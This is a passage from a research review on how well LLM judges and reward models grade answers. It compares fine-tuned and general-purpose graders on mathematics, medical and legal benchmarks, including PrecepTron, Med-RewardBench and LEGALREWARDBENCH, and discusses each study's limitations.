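In mathematics, all nine judges trained on old answers did worse on new ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges are not future-proof. But in the same results, the base models, which had no judge training, also did worse on the new answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average loss was about 3.5 points for the base models and 3.6 for the judges, so most of the decline seems to come from the new answers being harder to judge.

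The refresh advantage is better evidence that old training data is a handicap, because it compares two judges on the same answers. Retraining on new answers added between 0.3 and 7.6 points in mathematics and between 1.3 and 4.4 on the multiple-choice questions. Even so, an outdated judge was far better than an untrained one. The table shows accuracy on new answers to unseen mathematics problems, using the combined training method:

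| Base model | No judge training | Trained on old answers | Trained on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Retrained judges also graded old answers about as well as the old judges did. In mathematics, the difference ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1, so a developer could usually replace the old judge with the new one. Giving the old judge some extra training on new answers takes less computing. Singh and colleagues describe this as a more balanced way to adapt, but it improved the three DPO judges' grading of new answers by only 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 for training from scratch on new answers.

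New questions were a clearer problem. Question generalization is a judge's accuracy on questions it never saw in training minus its accuracy on new answers to questions it did see. This difference was negative for 17 of 18 judges in mathematics. The largest drop was for a judge built on Mistral-24B, which fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. The base model scored about 38% on both sets, so the unseen questions were no harder. The judge may have memorized solutions to the training problems, since each training pair reveals which answer is right.

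A test that reuses training questions will therefore overstate how well a judge handles new work. The unseen questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so performance could drop further in another field.

### Criteria the judge has not seen

Organizations often want to grade by their own criteria, such as whether a chatbot's reply could damage a company's reputation. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested five specialized models on such tasks. One was Prometheus 2, a general-purpose judge. Its developers trained one model to score single answers and another to compare pairs, then combined their weights, according to The Decoder's *Open source model Prometheus 2 can evaluate other language models*. The other four (Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma) were safety filters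 trained to detect harmful content.

On average, all five did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model with a simple prompt. The ShieldGemma models did about as well as guessing. Prometheus 2 beat the general model only at spotting personal information. Granite 3 Guardian, which was built to detect harmful content, beat the general model on four of the six kinds of harmful content.

The result supports using specialized models only for their intended tasks, but it is weaker evidence about judge training in general, because four of the five models were never meant to follow custom criteria. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that Prometheus 2 may have done worse because they asked for a yes-or-no verdict, which it had not been trained to give, or because it had no reference answers.

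The choice of Qwen2.5 7B for the comparison also favoured the general model, because it was the only general model with 8 billion parameters or fewer to pass an earlier round on samples of the same data. Mistral 7B, from the model family on which Prometheus 2 was built, was among those that failed, so a weak base model could explain part of the gap. The data was also limited to 534 examples, all labelled by one person.

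### The case for small judges

Fine-tuned judges can still save money if a stronger model handles the difficult cases. An earlier version of *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) measured a judge's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible next words, adjusted for its base model's confidence. GPT-4 then took over the half of the cases where the judge was less confident. This raised JudgeLM's average accuracy over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, for half the cost of using GPT-4 on everything.

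Newer judges are also much better than the first ones. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several large models judge pairs of chatbot answers, discuss their disagreements and reach a verdict. They kept about 8,500 discussions in which the panel's verdict matched the human label, and trained Qwen3-14B to write the whole discussion by itself. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and the changes in judgment that led to them.

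In a matched comparison, training raised accuracy from 72.3% to 87.5% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content, and from 86.2% to 91.3% on RewardBench, another set of paired answers. The discussions themselves seem to have helped. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on them scored 83.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 76.3% for one trained on verdicts alone. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite with JudgeLM, where adding written reasoning to the training data lowered accuracy. The newer base model may have been better able to use written reasoning.

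JudgePanel judged 100 pairs in 1.5 minutes, compared with 2.9 minutes for a full panel with 260 billion parameters in total, but the full panel was more accurate, at 94.5% on RewardBench. JudgePanel beat judge-tuned models of up to 70 billion parameters on all four benchmarks in the study. But DeepSeek-R1 70B, a general model, had the best average rank of the 12 models compared with JudgePanel, so judge training had not given most of those models an advantage over a strong generalist.

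JudgePanel can also adapt to a new field. Qian and colleagues took 200 to 500 labelled pairs, had the panel write discussions of them, and used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune the judge on the results. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 3.5 points on the four benchmarks. They saw gains with as few as 200 pairs and little benefit beyond 500. Clinicians in Croxford and colleagues' study needed 10 minutes per item, and at that rate an expert would take about 83 hours to label 500 pairs.

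That is affordable for many organizations, but the evidence comes from general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding. It doesn't cover standards specific to a profession, such as programmers' preferences or lawyers' grading. Like the training, the tests all used pairs of answers, so they don't show whether JudgePanel can handle another format.

Some small models judge well without any judge training. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 general models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on marking answers correct or incorrect against a reference answer. The best, Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time with a verdict of at most ten tokens, and a version with 3.8 billion parameters reached 88.2%.

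These figures need the same caution as any raw agreement rate. On one of the eight sets, a collection of school mathematics problems, the two models that supplied the answers were right 95% and 82% of the time, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have scored about 89%.

Performance also varied by subject. With ten-token verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9% on mathematics but only 58.7% on general reasoning, while Phi-4's gap was about 10 points. A grader can easily match a mathematical answer against a reference, but needs to do more than that to judge common sense.

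The ranking changed again when Laddha and colleagues had the models score whole conversations from 1 to 5 and compared their scores with those of much larger models. Phi-4 fell from first place to ninth, with a correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length before answering, came first with 0.57. A developer who chose a judge for its skill at checking answers against a key could therefore end up with a poor judge of open-ended work, even if no fine-tuning had narrowed the model's skills.

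## Which models grade medical answers most like physicians?

General-purpose models agree closely with physicians on well-defined tasks, such as scoring a summary of a patient's records. They are less reliable on open-ended clinical reasoning, where a much smaller model trained on physicians' scores can do about as well as the best general-purpose models. Training on medical texts alone has so far not produced better graders.

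### General-purpose graders in practice

Most graders of medical answers are generalists. Li and colleagues found that 43 of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed used graders with no medical specialization, and 27 relied only on OpenAI's GPT models.

Agreement with experts was highest for structured documentation (0.82 to 0.93), lower for semi-structured assessments (0.64 to 0.79), and lowest for complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71). These ranges are only a rough guide because they combine different statistics, including macro F1 and ICC. Li and colleagues also give a wider range, 0.47 to 0.90, for diagnostic reasoning.

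Two studies used well-structured grading tasks. Croxford and colleagues had clinicians and models score summaries of patients' records with the same questionnaire, which covers nine qualities such as accuracy and organization. The o3-mini ICC of 0.818 comes from this study. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians and a model sorted a chatbot's replies to surgical patients into the same four categories. They agreed 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

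The evidence is weaker than one might expect from 49 studies. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. Only 13 studies tested the grader for any kind of bias, and none tested whether it could tell a minor error from a life-threatening one. Li and colleagues also warn that a GPT model grading another GPT model's text may overlook errors that both tend to make. An expert could notice such errors, but the 13 studies without experts lacked that check.

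An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found that GPT-4 agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each answered 25 comparisons in their own field, choosing between a response from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert and judge the same pairs. It agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 64% and 72%. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

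Without the instruction to act as an expert, GPT-4's agreement was 64% and 60%. With 25 questions per field, a four-point gain is one question, so this is hardly evidence that the instruction helped. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and its results are a poor guide to current models.

The experts' written reasons are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to an answer that failed to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like these. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm an anxious reader.

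### PrecepTron

PrecepTron is the most thorough attempt so far to train a grader to score as physicians do. To build and test it, Buckley and colleagues assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to 5,250 answers. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The experiments used five tasks:

- **Conference cases:** listing possible diagnoses for difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, graded by Bond score.
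- **Landmark cases:** explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis, graded on the 19-point rubric.
- **Grey Matters cases:** deciding how to manage a patient, with a separate rubric for each question.
- **Healer notes:** writing a consultation note, graded on a 10-point rubric that covers the summary of the case and the arguments for and against each diagnosis.
- **Emergency cases:** diagnosing real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital, also graded by Bond score.

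The base model was Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. Buckley and colleagues trained a separate low-rank adapter for each rubric. The conference and emergency cases used the same rubric, so they shared an adapter. They trained on 20% of each task's cases, or on two cases if the task had fewer than ten, which came to between 2 and 46 cases per task. Physicians scored many more answers than there were cases. The two Landmark training cases, for example, came with 93 scored answers.

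Most of the training answers were good, so the model might have learned to give everything a high score. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues grouped the answers by low, middle and high scores, then repeated answers in the smaller groups until each group matched the largest or reached five times its original size. For example, 70 high-scoring, 20 middle-scoring and 10 low-scoring answers would become 70, 70 and 50.

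This balanced resampling mattered most on the Healer notes. Without it, kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the model gave the most common scores too often, though accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%. On the other four tasks kappa hardly changed, and on three of them the model was 2 to 4 points more accurate without resampling. Resampling is therefore a sensible precaution, but most of PrecepTron's improvement came from training on the physicians' scores.

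The table shows results on cases the developers kept out of training. A Bond score counts as accurate if it is within one point of the physicians' score, and any other score counts as accurate if it differs from the physicians' score by no more than 10% of the rubric's maximum. The figure in brackets is quadratic-weighted kappa.

| Grader | Conference | Landmark | Grey Matters | Healer | Emergency |
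|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% (0.65) | 30% (0.54) | 71% (0.86) | 75% (0.58) | 87% (0.72) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% (0.56) | 28% (0.48) | 84% (0.88) | 82% (0.81) | 91% (0.77) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% (0.62) | 68% (0.80) | 80% (0.88) | 78% (0.71) | 86% (0.73) |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% (0.55) | 46% (0.62) | 72% (0.75) | 76% (0.54) | 87% (0.68) |
| PrecepTron | 92% (0.71) | 61% (0.80) | 80% (0.78) | 81% (0.80) | 91% (0.60) |
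| Physicians | 92% (0.68) | 67% (0.92) | 95% (0.90) | 77% (0.83) | 88% (0.66) |

In the matched comparison with Qwen3-32B, training raised accuracy by 4 to 15 points on all five tasks and raised kappa on four.

The comparison with the larger models is closer. PrecepTron was clearly the best grader of the conference cases, but Gemini beat it on the Landmark cases, 68% to 61%, and Claude was slightly more accurate on the Grey Matters cases and Healer notes. Averaged over the five tasks, PrecepTron had higher accuracy than Gemini (81% to 79%) but slightly lower kappa (0.74 to 0.75). A hospital that could use either would have little reason to prefer one based on these figures alone. All three larger models now have stronger successors.

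The general models' weakest results came partly from grading too harshly. On the Landmark cases, physicians gave 74% of the available points on average, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude gave 57%. A grader that scores 15 points too low will usually miss a 10% margin even if it ranks the answers well. Adding 15 points to each of GPT-5's scores might have closed much of the gap without any training. But each task would need its own correction, since Claude was harsher than the physicians on the conference cases and more lenient on the emergency cases.

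On the emergency cases, training raised accuracy from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60, the lowest of any grader in the table. Since this kappa penalizes large errors most, PrecepTron may have made fewer but larger errors. Kappa averaged 0.63 over three training runs, so the drop was not just bad luck in one run. This task is the closest of the five to everyday hospital work, and an untrained general model may be the safer grader for it.

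### Limits of the comparison

PrecepTron was trained on physicians' scores, whereas GPT-5, Claude and Gemini received only the published rubrics. Buckley and colleagues tested whether prompting could replace this training, but only on Qwen3-32B. Adding five scored examples to its prompt lowered its accuracy on the Healer notes from 76% to 67%. An automatic search for a better prompt lowered its accuracy on the Grey Matters cases from 72% to 63%. They therefore recommend fine-tuning over prompting, but a larger model might use the same examples better.

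Other studies don't show how much of PrecepTron's success depends on changing the model's weights. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM graders in healthcare, reports that in Croxford and colleagues' study, o3-mini did best with five worked examples, but examples made GPT-4o and some other models worse. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) calibrated a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to six physicians' scores without changing its weights. For each criterion, they searched for the instruction that would bring the model's scores closest to the physicians'. We can't know how much the weight changes matter until someone gives GPT-5 or Gemini the same scored examples that PrecepTron learned from.

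The number of patients was also small. The 185 answers in the Landmark test concern only four cases, and the Grey Matters test has only three. A grader could do well on these cases and worse on other patients. The confidence intervals for the Landmark results leave out this uncertainty because they treat answers about the same patient as independent.

The comparison with physicians slightly favours the models, for the same reason as in MedHELM. Where several physicians had scored an answer, the models' figures measure agreement with the physicians' consensus or average score, while the physicians' figures measure agreement between individuals.

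PrecepTron's scores also reflect the standard of the one panel it learned from. In one experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5 only the first words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5 listed an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders as possible diagnoses. The true diagnosis was a hole between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier procedure to treat one of those rhythm disorders. PrecepTron gave the list a 5, the score for a list that contains the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest it may reflect the leniency of the physicians whose scores PrecepTron learned from.

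A grader that follows a rubric exactly as physicians do will also reproduce the rubric's faults, which can include giving high marks to a wrong diagnosis. On all four Landmark test cases, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points after reading no more than the first 50 tokens of the case. In three of the four, none of the three diagnoses it listed was correct. It could still score well because the rubric gives points for plausible reasoning and sensible next steps.

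PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies, including the finding that GPT-4 reasoned about diagnoses and treatment at least as well as physicians using conventional resources. This supports using PrecepTron in place of the original panels to test newer models, but it is weaker evidence about individual grades.

### Medical knowledge and practice in judging

PrecepTron is a general model that was trained to grade, but a developer could instead start with a model already trained on medicine. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models judge answers about medical images. The benchmark has 1,026 questions, each with an image and two answers. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six qualities, including accuracy and relevance, and 32 models then compared the same answers on those qualities.

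The five medical models agreed with the practitioners 51% to 58% of the time, not much better than guessing. OpenAI's o1, a general model, did best at 68.9%, but GPT-4o, also a general model, agreed only 52.1% of the time. The medical models were also mostly small and old. LLaVA-Med, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, scored 54.8%, and LLaVA-v1.5, a general model of the same size and year, scored 54.4%, so medical training seems to have made little difference to judging in this case.

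Training a general model on judgments helped a little. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 10,000 questions, which raised its agreement with practitioners from 52.2% to 57.5%. A second version, trained by direct preference optimization, reached 54.9%, a gain small enough to be chance. The training labels came from Qwen2-VL-72B, a larger model in the same family that agreed with the practitioners only 65.3% of the time, so labels from clinicians might have helped more. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the next generation of the small model, reached 65.0% without any of this training. Its improvement over Qwen2-VL-7B was more than twice the gain from fine-tuning.

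The benchmark's standard is also less certain than it looks. Ding and colleagues checked 84 of the cases that the practitioners had found uncertain and report that at least two of the three agreed on every answer, which is guaranteed when three people choose between two options. They also report that all three agreed on most of the six qualities, which is better evidence for the standard.

*MedVAL* (2025) trains models for the narrower task of judging whether a medical text is factually consistent with its source. The grader assigns one of four risk levels and flags text that is unsafe to use. Twelve physicians rated 840 AI-written texts as a standard, and the researchers tested ten models on six tasks with and without the method. They report that the method brings models close to physicians' reliability in flagging unsafe text. The task suits a trained grader because the grader has the source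 to check against. If a summary gives the wrong dose, a model can detect that it contradicts the record without knowing which dose is right. However, the grader would miss an error that was already in the record.

The best-known comparison of general and medical AI tested how well models answer questions, not how well they grade answers. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues compared general models with AI tools built for clinicians. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against two such tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The general models won all three evaluations. In one, the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries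 in Google Search, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) describes a heated debate over the result. One reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) saw fundamental flaws in the design and conclusions of an early version of the paper, but accepted that general models may well score highly on standard benchmarks.

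The study provides little evidence about which models make good graders, because it tested how well models answer questions and because the clinical tools are not medical versions of the models they were compared with. Buckley and colleagues cite it as an example of using LLM graders to decide whether medicine needs specialized models. Its conclusion therefore depends partly on those graders being reliable.

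### Errors that physicians catch and graders miss

A chatbot's answer can be accurate and still leave out something the patient needs to know. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders notice such omissions. One dataset, MedExpert, contains 540 chatbot answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had recorded what each answer left out and how much harm the omission could do. The other dataset contains 1,281 conversations selected from HealthBench.

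The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures the probability that a grader rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5. The graders' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. To find 90% of the incomplete answers using these graders, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers, no fewer than if they picked answers at random.

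Medical training did not help with grading medical answers. OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model built on Llama 3, never exceeded an AUC of 0.59, while the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.65. The comparison is not fully matched, because Llama 3.3 is a later release than OpenBioLLM's base model.

Graders and clinicians often cited different omissions even when they agreed that an answer was incomplete. They cited the same omission in only 24.6% of these cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. For example, when a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights, the clinician noted that the answer didn't tell her to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen. The grader instead cited the lack of any mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia or explanation of when to stop and seek care. A statistic based on verdicts would count this as a success, but revising the answer to address the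 grader's criticism would make it longer without adding the clinician's warning.

When the grader passed an answer that the clinician had found incomplete, it had failed to detect the missing information in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the rubric. Adding worked examples to the prompt of the simplest rubric reduced this share from 77% to 50%, but the share in which the grader detected the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27 points. The examples helped graders find omissions but not judge which ones were dangerous. When the grader wrongly failed an answer, it had usually demanded details the clinician considered inessential.

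These results call for some caution, partly because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three graders, also decided whether a grader's reasons matched the clinician's. On HealthBench, the "clinician" verdicts came from another model applying the clinicians' criteria. The graders did worst on MedExpert, where the verdicts came directly from clinicians. But the strongest grader in the study was GPT-5 Mini, so a larger model might do better.

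Reference answers make grading easier but introduce their own errors. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model, to mark the answers. Six medical experts marked a sample using the same reference answers. The comparison covered 743 answers, after the researchers excluded invalid questions and one expert whose marks differed sharply from the others'. DeepSeek's kappa with the experts was 0.649.

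The experts' kappa with one another was 0.921, though this figure comes from only 15 shared questions and excludes the expert who disagreed most. Even so, the gap is large. In open-ended clinical reasoning, by contrast, low agreement among physicians may explain a grader's poor result.

The grader was too lenient, passing 270 answers while the experts passed 220. These totals and the kappa imply that it passed about 83 of the 523 answers the experts failed, and failed about 33 of the 220 they passed. The experts therefore failed nearly a third of the answers that the grader passed.

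A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and identified six patterns:

- The answer contained unnecessary extra material, and that material included an error.
- It addressed a reasonable reading of the question, but not the one that the examiners had intended.
- It was less specific than the reference answer.
- It used medical terms that don't exist, such as hybrids of Polish and English.
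- It used real terms with the wrong meaning.
- It misspelled medical terms.

Lasik and colleagues conclude that the grader relied too much on overlap in wording between an answer and the reference. This would explain the first pattern well, because an answer that contains the expected diagnosis has high overlap, and adding a false statement after the diagnosis doesn't lower it. Some of the other disagreements are less serious, since a misspelled term or an unexpected but reasonable reading won't necessarily mislead a clinician.

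Such errors matter most when differences between models are small. On the open-ended questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 46.8% and MedGemma-27B, its medical version, scored 43.3%. The same lenient grader scored both models. If it graded one model's style more leniently than the other's, that could account for the whole difference.

### Grading inside the hospital

A hospital that wants to check AI-written notes or diagnoses has to give the grader patient information. The largest general models run on their developers' computers, so using one usually means sending that information to an outside company. Patients may object, and many hospitals forbid it. Buckley and colleagues could not test whether GPT-5, Claude and Gemini favoured their own answers on the emergency cases, because the case descriptions could not leave the hospital. They also left these cases out of the public version of GRAND-ROUNDS.

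PrecepTron avoids the problem because it can run on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a hospital can own. For a hospital in this position, the important comparison is between PrecepTron and other models it could run itself. PrecepTron was more accurate than all five open general models in the study on four of the tasks, and it matched or beat them on the emergency cases. On those cases, however, three of the five had a kappa that was higher than PrecepTron's or within a point of it.

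Privacy is a reason to run a grader locally, but it's a reason to specialize only if local general models aren't good enough. Those models are improving quickly. Without any training as a grader, the newer Qwen3.5-9B matched the 73% average accuracy over the five tasks of Qwen3-32B, a model more than three times its size. Buckley and colleagues tested no open general model with more than 32 billion parameters. Larger ones such as GPT-OSS-120B might do better, though they need more hardware.

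Training the grader takes less of physicians' time than a full panel. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 answers, each scored by at least two physicians. At 10 minutes per score, this would take between 17 and 33 hours of physicians' time. The sample should include both good and poor answers, because a grader trained only on good answers learns little about recognizing bad ones. The hospital also needs to keep some scored cases out of training and test the grader on them, even if it has performed well elsewhere, because the same model can be too harsh on one task and too lenient on another.

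## Which models grade legal work most like lawyers?

The strongest general-purpose models did best in a large benchmark of legal answers, and a model trained on legal texts did no better than a general model of the same size. Specialized training has helped more with narrow tasks, such as checking whether a set of documents supports an answer. Marking a complete legal judgment is harder. A general model gave high marks to three AI-written judgments that official examiners in Poland failed.

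### Five levels of legal skill

Huang and colleagues released LEGALREWARDBENCH in October 2026. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to questions mainly about Chinese law, and a grader chooses the better answer in each pair. Its 41 tasks range from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment.

About 30 models wrote the answers. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, scored most of the answers against it. Three tasks were scored mechanically instead. For example, a predicted prison sentence started with 100 points and lost one for each month it differed from the real sentence. The researchers then paired answers with clearly different scores, and five master's students in law spent a total of 560 hours checking which answer in each pair was better. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if the student agreed with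 the automatic scores.

Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's general-purpose model, chose the better answer 86.85% of the time. The two best fine-tuned reward models were Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM, which writes out its assessment and reached 78.25%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which outputs only a score and reached 78.14%. LegalOne-8B, the model trained on Chinese legal texts, scored 74.68%. The general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 75.69% with extended reasoning and 76.60% without it. The table uses the 76.60% figure because LegalOne also ran without extended reasoning.

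| Level | Example | Pairs | Claude Opus 4.7 | Skywork (Qwen3-8B) | LegalOne-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reciting a statute | 306 | 91.8% | 77.1% | 83.5% | 75.5% |
| Understanding | Extracting a timeline of events | 228 | 81.4% | 70.6% | 65.8% | 71.9% |
| Analysis | Identifying the disputed issues | 377 | 87.0% | 84.1% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Decision | Predicting a sentence | 296 | 87.5% | 79.7% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
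| Writing | Drafting an indictment | 124 | 82.7% | 72.6% | 54.8% | 71.4% |
| All | | 1,331 | 86.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% | 76.6% |

LegalOne-8B and Qwen3-8B are the same size, but Huang and colleagues don't say which model LegalOne was built from, so this is not a matched comparison. LegalOne beat Qwen3-8B by 8 points on knowledge questions, where familiarity with the statute can help a grader spot a misquotation. On writing questions, it trailed by more than 16 points and did little better than guessing. These questions were over four times as long as the average question, so the low score may reflect difficulty with long documents as well as with judging. Huang and colleagues conclude that solving legal tasks and evaluating legal answers are not necessarily related abilities.

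They also conclude that general models mostly outperform fine-tuned reward models, but much of that gap probably comes from model size. Seven fine-tuned graders in the benchmark have names that show which general model they were built from, and six of them scored higher than that model. Skywork's version of Llama-3.2-3B gained the most, scoring 71.4% compared with the original's 56.2%. The other five that improved gained between 1.5 and 3.5 points, and the seventh lost 0.3. Training a judge on general preferences therefore seems to help a little with legal answers, though a small fine-tuned judge still scores below a much larger general model, just as JudgeLM and other fine-tuned judges of its time usually scored below GPT-4.

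### Do the labels favour general models?

Gemini's scores determined which answer counted as better in all but 182 of the pairs, provided the students agreed. The benchmark therefore leaves out every pair on which a student overruled Gemini, and a legal specialist might have had an advantage on those pairs.

Suppose Gemini and the students agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and the researchers discard the other 20. A general grader that tends to choose as Gemini does is right on 90% of the 80 pairs but only 30% of the 20. A specialist is right on 80% of both. Over all 100 pairs, the specialist is slightly better, with 80 correct choices to the general grader's 78. But on the 80 pairs that remain, the general grader scores higher, with 90% correct to the specialist's 80%.

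Two results suggest that this bias does not fully explain the general models' lead. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.95%, behind both Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas other Gemini models should have done best if the labels mostly reflected Gemini's preferences. Claude also led on decision tasks, where nearly half of the pairs were scored mechanically. But GPT-5.5 reached only 73.0% on those tasks, below Skywork's 79.7%, so not every strong general model has this advantage.

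Huang and colleagues also tested whether the better graders were useful outside the benchmark. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, wrote four answers to each of 100 questions, 50 from each of two other legal benchmarks, and ten graders each picked one answer per question. Ranking the graders by the quality of their picks gave almost the same order as LEGALREWARDBENCH, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the benchmark measures more than a preference for Gemini-like answers. The practical benefit was modest, with the average score rising from 51.0 for a single answer to 54.3 when Claude Opus 4.5 chose among four, and to 52.4 when Skywork's Qwen3-8B version chose.

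Claude's 87% also doesn't show that it grades better than humans. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time, or 84% with ties excluded. But Claude was scored only on pairs that had already passed a test of agreement, which makes them easier than a random sample of legal disputes.

The annotators did not always judge independently of Gemini. On writing tasks, they could read its reasons for each score because the documents were so long. Their agreement with one another on these tasks was 96%, compared with 65% to 76% at the other levels. Writing may have been easier to compare, but access to the same explanations probably also raised agreement.

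### Training on 39,000 legal pairs

Since general judge training helped only slightly, Huang and colleagues tried to train a legal reward model. They used 39,000 pairs of answers, each made up of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a question. GPT-5.2 had scored the answers against reference answers. About 33,000 of the pairs came from judicial examination questions, and the rest came from data used in LegalDelta, an earlier method for training models in legal reasoning. They trained two kinds of grader from each of two general models, one that outputs only a score and one that writes an assessment before choosing.

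| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Trained to output a score | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Trained to write an assessment | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| Prompt with a reference answer, no training | 82.3% | 71.1% |

In these matched comparisons, the effects of training differed between the two models. Qwen3-8B gained 3.3 points when trained to write assessments but lost 2.7 when trained to output a score. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.0 and 6.8 points, respectively. Huang and colleagues describe the gains from training as limited and inconsistent, which fits Qwen3-8B better than Qwen2.5-7B.

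The two scoring models scored within half a point of each other, even though their base models had scored 10 points apart. This suggests that performance was limited by the training data rather than the base model's legal knowledge. The scoring format is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because Skywork's grader uses the same format and reached 78.1% after training on general preferences. The best and worst of six answers often differ in obvious ways, which may have kept the models from learning to make finer distinctions.

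Showing the grader a reference answer helped Qwen3-8B more than either kind of training. It also helped larger models, raising Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost as high as Claude without a reference. For a law firm that can't send client documents to an outside company, a small local model with a good reference answer may be a practical alternative to a frontier model.

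The advantage of seeing a reference answer has limits. The annotators had used the reference answers to write the rubrics, so a grader that saw the reference also saw part of the standard behind the labels. On writing tasks, accuracy fell with the reference from 68.6% to 65.3% for GPT-4o and from 71.8% to 66.5% for Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese general model. Lawyers can draft a good pleading in many ways, and a grader may penalize one that differs from the reference. Asking models to write their own rubric before judging did not work as a substitute for a reference. It lowered Claude's accuracy by about a point and Kimi's by nearly nine, perhaps because the rubrics relied on generic criteria such as clarity and left out the legal issues in the case.

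### Training a grader to reward caution

A month earlier, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) had reported much larger gains from training. Its benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench but tests a different skill. Many legal AI tools retrieve passages from a document library and base their answers on them. A good answer should be grounded, meaning that the passages support it, and the tool should abstain if the passages don't contain enough information.

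The benchmark uses 100 expert-written questions about the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Franzone and colleagues gave four models ten passages per question. One passage contained the answer in half of the cases, and none did in the rest. Another general model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled every response. A supported answer ranked above a refusal when the passages contained the answer, but when they did not, a refusal ranked above any answer, even a correct one.

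This produced 1,220 pairs, and in 957 of them the preference depended on whether to answer or abstain. No lawyer checked the labels. When three other models relabelled the responses, 92% of the original preferences stayed the same, but agreement among models can't rule out a shared misunderstanding of the law.

The graders in this study did not write a verdict. Franzone and colleagues calculated how likely the model would be to write each response itself and counted the likelier one as its choice. On the legal benchmark the score of a response $y$ with $T$ tokens was

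$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ contains the question and the passages. Dividing by $T$ matters because a plain sum falls with every additional token, which favours short responses. By this measure Ministral-8B, a small general model, chose correctly 59.3% of the time before training.

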